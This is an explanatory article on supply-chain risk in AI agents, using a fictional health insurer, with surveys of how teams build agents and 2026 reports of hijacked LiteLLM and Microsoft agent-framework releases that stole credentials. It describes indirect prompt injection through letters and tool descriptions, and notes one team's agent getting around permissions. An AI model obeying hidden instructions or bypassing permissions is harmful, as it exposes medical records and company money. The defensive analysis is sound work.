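# Building AI Agents In-House or with Third-Party Tools: Supply-Chain Risk and Inherited Vulnerabilities

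## What an AI agent is built from and where the parts come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and receives the results before choosing again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. A team can rent an agent as a hosted service, assemble one from published frameworks and libraries, or write its own program around a model. In each case, much of the agent's code and data comes from outside the team. Some of that material contains accidental mistakes, and sometimes an attacker has tampered with it. Engineers call both problems supply-chain risk.

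The example throughout is a fictional health insurer that receives letters from doctors asking it to pay for treatments. Its agent reads each letter, looks up the patient's policy, and either files an approval in the claims system or passes the case to a clerk. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the 20 teams interviewed runs agents on the doctors' side, which prepare clinicians' requests for insurance approval and obtain the approval.

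### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own" and that the surrounding program runs the tools. The program sends the model the conversation so far and the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call or the program reaches its step limit.

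In pseudocode:

```
conversation = [instructions, letter]

repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
    reply = ask_model(conversation, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    for each call in reply:
        result = run_tool(call.name, call.arguments)
        add result to conversation

hand the case to a clerk
```

The code above is nearly complete, but a real program also has to handle replies that stop for other reasons, such as a length limit or a refusal by the model. `run_tool` is the line to watch, because that is where the insurer's program queries the policy database and writes to the claims system, using whatever passwords and keys the team has given it.

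An agent's conversation history grows with each step. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that the company's coding agent, Codex, sends the whole history with every request, so the total data sent rises with the square of the number of steps. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. When the history gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The retained history matters for security because a sentence from a doctor's letter that enters the conversation at step two is still in the model's input at step twenty, when the agent decides whether to file the approval, unless the shortening dropped it.

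### What frameworks add

The loop is small, so a framework is useful mostly for what surrounds it. An agent that works through letters overnight should survive a server crash, retry failed requests, and keep a record of what it did with each patient's case. It may also need memory that lasts from one letter to the next, ready-made connectors to email and databases, and a way to share the job with other agents. Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, supplies session storage, memory, telemetry, code that can intercept an agent's actions, and workflows that save checkpoints and wait for a human decision.

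Some of these products also run on others. LangChain, a company that maintains several open-source packages for agents, distinguishes three kinds of product. Frameworks provide the loop and integrations, runtimes keep long jobs going through failures, and harnesses come with tools, prompts and subordinate agents already written. The company's LangChain framework and Deep Agents harness both run on its LangGraph runtime, so a team that installs either one also installs LangGraph.

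Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to start by calling a model directly, since many designs take only a few lines of code. It warns that the extra layers in frameworks can hide the underlying prompts and responses, and says that wrong assumptions about what a framework is doing are a common source of customer error. A developer who doesn't know what text a framework sends to the model is also less likely to notice when that text changes.

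### From rented to in-house

"In-house" covers a range of arrangements. At one end, the vendor runs nearly everything, and customers depend on its product plans as well as its code. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presented a visual canvas for building agents from templates and prebuilt connectors; one customer reported building and running its first workflow in under two hours. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that the canvas would close on November 30 and directed customers who wanted to keep their workflows as code to its software kit.

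OpenAI covers the rest of the range with two APIs, which are interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, and an SDK, a library that makes those requests easier to write. Its documentation rates the integration effort as low for the Agents API, where OpenAI runs the loop and saves the agent's progress. The effort is medium for the Agents SDK, an open framework whose loop runs inside the customer's application, and high for the Responses API, where the customer calls the model directly and builds the agent from scratch. From here on, an in-house agent is one whose control code the deploying team wrote, usually on top of direct API calls.

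Even at that end of the range, developers rely on a lot of other people's work. Anthropic's tutorial *Build a tool-using agent* has developers write the loop by hand before replacing it with a helper from the company's SDK. One version of its first exercise, a program with a single tool, is a shell script that uses no SDK but still relies on curl and jq, utilities that outside developers wrote. The model also comes from outside, unless the insurer trains its own.

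### The parts that come from outside

The model and the provider's SDK are hard to avoid. Many teams add a gateway library, such as LiteLLM, which sends requests to several model providers through one interface and therefore holds the API keys for all of them. Some teams also use a framework.

Tools can also come from outside, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The protocol's home page compares it to a USB-C port, a single socket for many devices. An agent connects to an MCP server and requests its list of tools. The server returns names, descriptions and argument formats, which the agent's program passes to the model. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that the model uses to choose its actions. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the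 list to change over time. It also requires agents to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but somebody still has to decide which servers to trust. A team also can't assume that its agent's existing protections cover these tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, applies to the built-in command tool but not to MCP tools, which must enforce their own limits.

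A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public site for skills, for their paper *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). About 44% contained executable code, and the rest were plain language. A skill's instruction file describes when to use the skill and provides a template for the command that runs it, with blanks for the model to fill in. The command then runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

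Prompt templates and embedded data are easier to overlook because they don't look like software. A template is text for the model that a developer copies and adapts. Embedded data includes example files, search indexes and model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The table shows how these parts might look for the insurer if its team writes its own loop instead of using a framework.

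| Part | Job in the insurer's agent | Who made it | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Runs the cycle shown above | The insurer's team | Own code repository |
| Claims tools | Look up policies, file approvals | The insurer's team | Own code repository |
| Model | Reads letters, chooses actions | A model provider | Over the provider's API |
| Provider SDK | Formats requests to the model | The same provider | PyPI, a public site for Python packages |
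| Gateway library | Switches to a second provider during outages; holds both keys | An open-source project | PyPI |
| Document reader | Extracts text from PDF letters | Volunteers | PyPI |
| Indirect packages | Check data, open network connections | Many authors the team never chose | PyPI, at the request of other packages |
| MCP server | Looks up diagnosis codes | A software vendor | Live connection to the vendor |
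| Skill | Summarises long medical letters | An individual author | ClawHub |
| Prompt template | Sets out how to weigh a request | A stranger, then the team | Copied from a public example |
| Search index | Finds similar past cases | The team, using an outside model | Weights from Hugging Face, a public site for models |

The team wrote two of these eleven parts entirely by itself. If it had chosen a framework, the part in the first row would also have come from outside. Using a framework would not have transferred responsibility to its supplier. Microsoft, for example, warns users of its framework that they connect third-party servers, agents and code "at your own risk".

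### Attacks and accidental flaws

The packages in the table are dependencies, which are packages a program needs to run. A developer lists the ones the program uses directly, and an installer downloads them from a registry, a public site such as PyPI or its JavaScript counterpart npm. The installer also downloads the packages that those packages need, which are called transitive dependencies. Developers often specify a range of versions, such as "version 2 or later", and the installer typically takes the newest release that fits. Two installations a week apart can therefore contain different code even if nobody on the team changed anything. Pinning each dependency to one exact version prevents this, but it also keeps out fixes until someone updates the pinned version.

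Agent frameworks often depend on one another. *ADK Arena* (2026) mapped the links among 51 of them and found that 14 depend on LangChain. It also found that 74% of the links between frameworks were undeclared, so a team that reads only the official list of requirements will miss most of them. A disruptive change to pydantic, a small library that checks the format of data, would affect 75% of the ecosystem.

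These channels can bring in inherited vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks, which differ in intent. An inherited vulnerability is an accidental flaw that enters a system with a component somebody else made. In a supply-chain attack, someone deliberately puts harmful code, text or data into a component that victims trust and install, for example by taking over the account of a package's maintainer. If an attacker hijacked the insurer's gateway library, the next release could copy both providers' keys as soon as the agent started. An accidental flaw in the document reader would have no effect until somebody sent a letter that triggered it.

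Li and colleagues point out that investigators need evidence of malicious behaviour to identify malicious code, but have to trace data and check versions to identify a vulnerability. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues had to remove three entries from their vulnerability data because these reported malicious releases, and a bug planted on purpose can look exactly like a careless one.

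A public catalogue of accidental flaws gives each known vulnerability an entry called a CVE. Security databases list the versions each vulnerability affects, so a scanner can compare those lists with what a program has installed. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found 388 external packages in the code of open-source language-model projects and collected 890 known vulnerabilities from their supply chain. A scanner match shows only that a flawed version is present. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if it is reachable, meaning that the attacker's input can get to it in the running system.

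Li and colleagues define this precisely with three sets: sources *S*, where outside data enters a program; sinks *K*, where data can do harm, such as a call that executes a command; and sanitizers *N*, checks that make data safe. The program is exposed if data can flow from a source in *S* to a sink in *K* without passing through *N*. In ordinary software the attacker supplies the source data directly, but with an agent the attacker controls only some content *c*, such as a letter, which the agent turns into a command *A(c)*. An attack on the skill therefore requires an unsanitized path through it, but that isn't enough, because the model may never write a command that carries the harmful text along that path. An attack can also bypass the skill, because the agent's own command line may execute the text before the skill starts.

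### Credentials, and text from strangers

A letter could direct an agent's actions through indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. These instructions reach the model in the same stream of text as the developer's, and nothing in the basic loop separates the two. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the order of authority that a deployment normally intends, with the developer first, then the operator, the user, and last the environment, which includes documents and tool results. Chu argues that most agents still treat the environment as highly trusted.

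This route is separate from a supply-chain attack, although an attacker can combine them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes a table of attackers that distinguishes someone who can tamper with packages, models or tool listings from someone who only controls a web page, PDF or email that the agent will later read. The second attacker needs no access to the insurer's software. An accidental flaw in the letter-summarising skill could turn that attacker's sentence into running code.

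Ordinary programs have flawed dependencies too, but agents call theirs differently. Li and colleagues observe that a developer writes and reviews the calls into a traditional package, whereas an agent selects a skill and builds its arguments at run time, partly from material supplied by strangers. The risk also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Natanzi and Tang note that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The insurer's agent can read medical records and commit the company's money, and it holds keys for the claims system and two model providers.

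The obvious safeguard is to have a person confirm each action. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but this is a "should", not one of the strict requirements it marks with "must". An insurer that bought an agent to save its clerks time has an incentive to let routine approvals go through without a person confirming them.

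## Surveys and interviews: why teams write their own agent code

The insurer's team could write its own control loop or use one from a framework. The most detailed evidence on how other companies choose comes from Pan and colleagues, who collected data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had agents in full production and six were in the final stage of a pilot. They also received 306 valid survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use.

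Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their agents in-house, calling a model provider's API directly. Of the other three, two used LangChain or LangGraph and one used DSPy, a library that can improve prompts automatically. Among questionnaire respondents, however, 61% of those who answered the question about their deployed system used a framework.

### The reasons teams gave

Interviewees cited flexibility, simplicity and company security policy as reasons for preferring in-house code. Pan and colleagues don't report how many teams gave each reason.

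Teams that write their own code for flexibility argue that production agents have to work with a company's own databases and internal systems, and that frameworks are too rigid for this. One company that supplies customer-facing agents wrote its own coordinating code because its clients' systems varied so much. Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners and concluded that connecting tools, memory and monitoring takes more development time than working on the model's behaviour. This integration work could also be a reason to use a framework with ready-made connectors. The review is better for broad themes than for counts, since conference talks favour success stories and vendors. A language model also extracted the findings from automatic transcripts, and the list of frameworks includes "Land Graph" and "Pedantic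 AI", apparently transcription errors for LangGraph and Pydantic AI.

Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used predefined workflows. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and the model has freedom only within each step. In the questionnaire, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents like these need few of a framework's features for planning long jobs or coordinating other agents. One team working on database queries wrote its own version of ReAct, a published pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Interviewees preferred small programs like this to a large framework and its dependencies.

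Two teams built prototypes with frameworks such as CrewAI, then wrote their own code for production to reduce the burden of dependencies. They are the clearest first-hand cases of teams leaving a framework, but both are anonymous. Pan and colleagues don't say how much work the change took or whether the new code had fewer faults.

The third reason was that some companies' security policies ban certain outside libraries, so their developers had to write replacements. A ban reflects a security department's view of a library and isn't evidence that the replacement is safer. Pan and colleagues did not compare the replacements with the banned libraries.

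*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb without mentioning security. It recommends a framework for prototypes, for projects that fit the framework's design, and for connecting many tools quickly. It recommends custom code when a team has strict limits on cost or response time, needs close control over what the model sees, or keeps running into bugs caused by the framework's abstractions. It also recommends custom code when the agent's surrounding program sets a company's product apart.

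### Cheaper code, more of it to review

Writing that custom code has become faster since most of these interviews. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, at 12 organisations, between February and May 2026. Sixteen said coding agents had sped up their own implementation work, and none reported a slowdown. One had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies, so an insurer's developers may not see the same gains.

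The work moved to reviewing code and evaluating the agent's behaviour. Lyu and colleagues say "comprehension debt" builds up when generated code enters a system faster than developers can understand it. This weakens the simplicity argument for in-house code. A short handwritten loop is easy to inspect, but thousands of generated lines that nobody has read closely may be as hard to follow as a framework. Outside changes also still affect in-house agents. Interviewees described agents whose performance rose or fell after the provider updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing.

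Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) also points to more in-house development. Temporal, which sells software for running long jobs reliably, surveyed 554 agent users in the United States and Britain. It reports that 92.3% had tried building an application they would previously have bought, but the survey question also covered teams that were only planning to build one. Of all respondents, 25.6% said they had succeeded and that it had a big impact. The question was about software in general, so it doesn't show how many teams replaced an agent framework.

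### Why 85% and 61% can both be right

Twenty interviews can't pin down a percentage. A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which underlying shares are compatible with a small random sample. For an observed share *p* among *n* teams, its two ends are:

```
[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / [ 1 + z²/n ]
```

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 17 in-house teams out of 20, the interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

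The 61% also comes from few respondents. Pan and colleagues asked about frameworks in an optional second half of the questionnaire. They report 29 answers, but their percentages match 17 framework users out of 28. The other 11, or 39%, did not report using one, with an interval of about 24% to 58%. This interval doesn't overlap with the one from the interviews, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. But both intervals assume random sampling, and neither group was a random sample.

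The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and at events about agents, and chose cases for variety. Fifteen of the 20 teams belonged to late-stage or mature companies, which are more likely to have spare engineers, older systems to connect and a security department that bans libraries. The people who answered the framework question had volunteered for the questionnaire and then agreed to continue past its main part, and it's hard to know which way that biases the result.

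The questionnaire and the interviews also distinguished in-house agents from framework-based ones differently. The questionnaire asked whether respondents used an openly available agent framework to implement their system. A developer who wrote the control loop but took a document loader from LangChain could reasonably answer yes, though an interviewer who heard the whole design might well have classed the same agent as in-house.

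Pan and colleagues also conclude that teams come to prefer custom code as their systems mature and scale. The two teams that left frameworks fit this conclusion, but there is little support for it in the questionnaire. If teams regularly dropped frameworks on the way to production, framework use should be lower among deployed systems than among all systems, including prototypes, but the shares were almost identical. Pan and colleagues infer that teams decide early and stay with their choice. This is also uncertain, because the full set had only 43 answers and about two-thirds of them came from the deployed systems.

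### Other counts

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses data from customers of the company's monitoring software. Anthropic, which sells models and agent-building tools, surveyed technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs* is a community survey of AI applications, including ones that aren't agents.

| Source | Whom or what it counted | Result |
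|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | 20 teams, 2025 | 85% wrote their agents in-house |
| Pan and colleagues, questionnaire | About 28 deployed systems, 2025 | 61% used a framework |
| Datadog (vendor) | Dependencies in customers' monitored services | Organisations using a framework rose from over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% in early 2026 |
| Anthropic (vendor) | More than 500 US technical leaders, late 2025 | 47% mixed ready-made and custom parts, 21% used only ready-made agents, 20% built their own |
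| DataTalks.Club | Community members, 2025–2026, several answers allowed | 56% used LangChain, 34% no framework, 19% one they had built |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Anthropic's 20% includes teams that build with developer toolkits, so some of them may use a framework. In the DataTalks.Club survey, one person could report using both LangChain and a home-made framework.

Datadog's count is the only one in the table based on software records rather than people's answers. It shows framework use growing at both small and large companies, which counts against the idea that the industry is moving away from frameworks, though experienced teams could still be dropping them while a larger number of newcomers adopt them. Datadog doesn't say which organisations the 18% is a share of, so it can't be compared directly with the 61%. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject.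 It argues that frameworks speed up development but hide extra steps and retries, so customers need detailed monitoring, which it sells. It also suggests using the monitoring data to find inefficient framework code and replace it with custom code.

Calling a whole agent "in-house" or "third-party" hides which parts a team built and which it bought. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 engineers about which layers they had built or bought. Amplify is an investment firm, and it ran the survey with Notion and Vercel, which makes one of the frameworks on Datadog's list. For running models, 45% had bought a service and 23% had built their own. Prompt management was the layer that teams most often built and least often bought. An in-house loop can therefore use several outside products. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used at least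 three models, and Datadog recommends sending requests to them through a gateway, so a team that rejects frameworks may still install a gateway library.

### What framework users gain and what they complain about

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, studied developers who use existing frameworks instead of writing their own agent code. They collected 11,910 GitHub discussions about projects that used any of ten frameworks. About half of the discussions concerned LangChain. They compared the frameworks on ease of learning, development speed, quality of abstractions, performance and maintainability.

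Speed is the best-supported advantage. Over 78% of the developers in these discussions said LangChain or AutoGen helped them test a prototype quickly. LangChain's ready-made parts let a developer add document search to a model in a few dozen lines of code. The insurer could use them to find out within days whether a model can read doctors' letters well enough to justify the project.

Developers start to complain about frameworks when a project departs from the standard pattern. About 42% of developers found that LangChain's nested layers slowed down complex or unusual work, and one had to go through seven layers of code to make one change. About 31% of projects using AutoGen had trouble connecting custom tools.

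Version conflicts accounted for 23.53% of the technical obstacles in a related set of 8,710 discussions. AutoGen's move from version 0.2 to 0.4 brought an incompatible design, split its community and left several competing packages on PyPI. CrewAI pins exact versions of LiteLLM and pydantic, which often causes conflicts when a developer combines it with another framework. Among the quarter of projects with the most GitHub stars, 96% used at least two frameworks. Because of these pins, a CrewAI user who needs a patched version of LiteLLM may also have to wait for CrewAI's maintainers to allow it.

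None of this shows that in-house code causes less trouble. Every project in the comparison used a framework, and people usually open a discussion when something has gone wrong. A company's private code has bugs too, but its developers rarely discuss them in public. The percentages are also rough. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to summarise and classify many of the discussions, and some of their figures don't agree. Tool-related problems are 14% of the total in the paper's introduction, but much the same problems are 25.61% in one of the findings in the results.

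Shared maintenance is the other main argument for frameworks. When a contributor repairs a flaw in LangChain, every team that installs the update benefits, whereas a team with its own loop has to find and repair its own mistakes. A popular framework also has more people who might notice a bug. Wang and colleagues counted 3,798 contributors to LangChain by July 2025 and about 272,000 projects that depended on it. But not every framework has this advantage, since OpenAI's experimental Swarm had only 15 contributors. Contributor counts also measure how many people have changed the code, which may differ greatly from how many have searched it for security flaws. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether larger communities find more security flaws, and security was not one of their five points of comparison.

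### Output quality comes before security

Security policy was one reason teams wrote their own code, but the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed generally put correct, high-quality output first. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to who uses the agents: 52% of the deployed agents in their questionnaire served a company's own employees, who can catch mistakes early. That explanation fits the interviewed teams less well, because 15 of the 20 served outside business customers.

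Respondents to the questionnaire ranked broad categories, and 38% put technical performance first. The rankings don't show how much security mattered, because no category covered it alone. Defence against attacks was only one item under "System Integration and Validation", and privacy came under "Compliance and User Trust".

LangChain is a framework vendor, but it asked about barriers more directly in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey. About a third of the 1,340 respondents named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, security came second, at 24.9%. One developer told Lyu and colleagues that everyone knows the danger but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

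These agents often handle data that an attacker would want. In the questionnaire by Pan and colleagues, 69% of systems retrieved confidential data, which matches 20 of 29 answers. The answer option covered any "non-public, confidential, or otherwise federated data", so some of the 20 may read nothing more sensitive than internal manuals. Others clearly handle more sensitive data, including the interviewed insurance team's agent, which handles medical records. That team relied on a contract forbidding its model provider to train on the data. The contract would not bind whoever wrote a gateway library or document reader that processes the same records.

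The interviewed teams mainly managed security by limiting what the agent could do:

- Six teams allowed their agents to read data but not change it. One agent that investigates outages writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer carries it out.
- Three teams ran agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. A code-migration agent tests its changes in a copy of the system before they reach the real one.
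- One team wrote wrapper APIs, a layer of functions between the agent and its production tools. The insurer could write one that files an approval for an open case and offers no other access to the claims database.
- One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Read-only access for agents seems to have become less common. Amplify Partners found that the share of agent-using teams whose agents could write data rose from 52% in 2025 to 89% in 2026. Notion (2026) reports from the same survey that 65% allowed writing with a person involved and 25% gave agents full autonomy. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

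These controls mostly guard against bad choices by the model. In the follow-up survey by Lyu and colleagues, about 81% of those who rated the practice considered it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, such as with sandboxes, minimal permissions and human approval. A hijacked package is harder to contain because its code can run without a tool call, so a clerk who approves each call wouldn't see it run. If the insurer's agent had read-only access to medical records, the package couldn't alter them through that connection, but it could copy every record the agent opened. Preventing that requires limits on the whole program, including which keys it can read and where it can send data.

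## Incident reports: hijacked releases of agent libraries in 2026

In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two widely used agent libraries. They hijacked the gateway library LiteLLM in March and October. In November they hijacked agent-framework, the package for Microsoft's Agent Framework. Each time, the added code searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker, without an agent calling a tool.

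LiteLLM's staff wrote detailed accounts of both attacks on their project. The November case rests mainly on security companies that took the malware apart.

### How a package can run without being imported

A Python program normally uses a package by naming it in an `import` statement, but an installed package can also run code every time Python starts. *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026) describes the mechanism. At startup, Python reads every file ending in `.pth` in the folder that holds installed packages. Packages use these files to tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`.

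Attackers used a `.pth` file in all three cases. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) also reports a backdoor in `sitecustomize.py` in the October release of LiteLLM. Python loads both files at startup, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started in the affected environment, such as a test suite or a code editor's background helper. By contrast, the malware in the hijacked Mistral package of May 2026 ran only when a program imported the package, according to LiteLLM (2026).

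If the insurer's developers searched their own code for `import litellm` and found nothing, they could still have the malware, because LiteLLM may have been installed as a dependency of another package. Uninstalling LiteLLM with pip, the standard installer, can run the malware again, because pip is a Python program. KBY Technologies attributes this warning to the security company JFrog. For the October release, PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, advised users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling with pip.

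### March: a compromised scanner exposes the publishing token

Attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems, and through it reached LiteLLM, which ran Trivy in its build process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how this happened. The build had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so it picked up a malicious one. All stages of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read those credentials even though it didn't need them.

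The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded malicious versions straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the file for the gateway server. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the malware even on machines where nobody used the gateway.

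The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, which are settings that often hold API keys. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also reports that if the malware found a credential for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines, it read all the secrets it could reach there and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the group. If the insurer ran its agent on Kubernetes, one bad installation could have exposed the keys to both model providers and the claims system, along with secrets belonging to unrelated programs.

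FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, found the malware by accident. An MCP plugin running in an engineer's code editor had brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malware's startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, and this repeated until the machine crashed. FutureSearch considers the runaway launching a bug in the malware. The engineer investigated the crash with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the company reported the package to PyPI.

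The attackers tried to disrupt the response by flooding the public GitHub report with automated comments and using hijacked maintainer accounts to close it, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. At 13:03 UTC, FutureSearch concluded that LiteLLM's author had very likely been "fully compromised". LiteLLM also suspected at first that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff attribute the compromise to a publishing credential exposed during the build. This agrees with PyPI's incident report, which, according to PyTorchKR's summary, found that the attackers stole the token through Trivy.

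The malware did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from pinned dependencies and did not use the packages on PyPI, where the attackers had uploaded the malware. Anyone who built their own image that day with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM may have included it.

### Counting the March downloads

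FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* used PyPI's public download records to estimate how widely the two versions spread. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports the result as 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

The count of 46,996 downloads is a poor estimate of the number of victims. PyPI Stats' *pydantic-ai-litellm*, a statistics page that draws on the same Google database, warns that download counts may include automated builds and mirrors (copies of the registry). An automated build may download a package dozens of times a day for a single team. But a company that keeps its own copy of PyPI might download a bad release once and pass it on to hundreds of machines, and the count would include only that one download.

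Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) put LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million a month, so it would normally get about 101,000 in 46 minutes. The malicious versions received a little under half that number. This comparison is rough because traffic varies through the day, but it suggests that many installations were set to use a fixed older version. Recent figures also show people staying on old versions. On pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026), a page of download statistics from early December, the second most downloaded version over the previous quarter was 1.83.10, which belongs to a series that LiteLLM began on March 30.

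FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions, while the other 283 had version rules that would have kept them out. Comet, whose product Opik depends directly on LiteLLM, lists CrewAI, DSPy and Browser-Use among the agent libraries that also do.

The 2,054 packages in the 88% could distribute malware only if somebody installed them during the attack, and some may have few users. The 88% is also a poor measure of carelessness, because library authors often accept a range of versions on purpose. Exact pins like CrewAI's can cause conflicts with other packages. The team that deploys the finished agent is in a better position to pin. The insurer could have recorded an exact version for every package, including the transitive ones, which would have kept it safe on March 24 even if every library it used accepted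 any version of LiteLLM.

### Why sources disagree about the March timing

LiteLLM reported that the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and FutureSearch put it at 46. Yet LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a period of more than five hours. This period is longer partly because it runs past the quarantine, which stopped new installations from PyPI, to the time when LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages, according to Dholakia and Jaff.

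But the shorter figures also conflict with other reported times. Counting 46 minutes from the first upload puts the quarantine at 11:25 UTC. Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, and FutureSearch says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. If all of this is correct, PyPI quarantined the packages before anyone had reported them. PyPI may have detected them on its own, but it seems more likely that one of the times is wrong and the packages were available for longer. The count of 46,996 would then be too low, because it covers only 46 minutes. LiteLLM's longer period is therefore the safer one for a team checking its own records.

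### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes the malware

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the project's final account of the second attack, traces it to a mistake on May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key. It still worked for anyone who had copied it, and 136 days later an attacker used it to log in.

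The internal system was an experimental platform for coding agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. For this, the platform needed a GitHub token, a credential that lets a program act on a user's behalf. A token limited to proposing changes would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker extracted it on October 10 and gained control of every repository. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check.

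That evening, the attacker also stole the tokens of two engineers who had maintainer privileges. The attacker used the owner's access to add temporary branches (parallel copies of the code) and ran automated jobs on them that collected credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these jobs minutes later. Wang also describes searches through LiteLLM's other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

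On October 21, the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated process that builds and publishes the library, fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker first proposed this as an ordinary change, but the repository's approval rules blocked it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change directly.

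A release also needed two people. Normally, an authorised engineer starts it and a special account, which works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, and suspects that the attacker used the two engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

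The pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which appeared on PyPI at about 11:39 UTC and as a container image at 11:46. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM's staff did not learn of the malicious release until shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California). PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

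Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that this malware took the model providers' keys directly from the gateway's database. It also collected cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI coding tools. A company that ran LiteLLM as a shared gateway for all its departments could lose all their keys from a single server.

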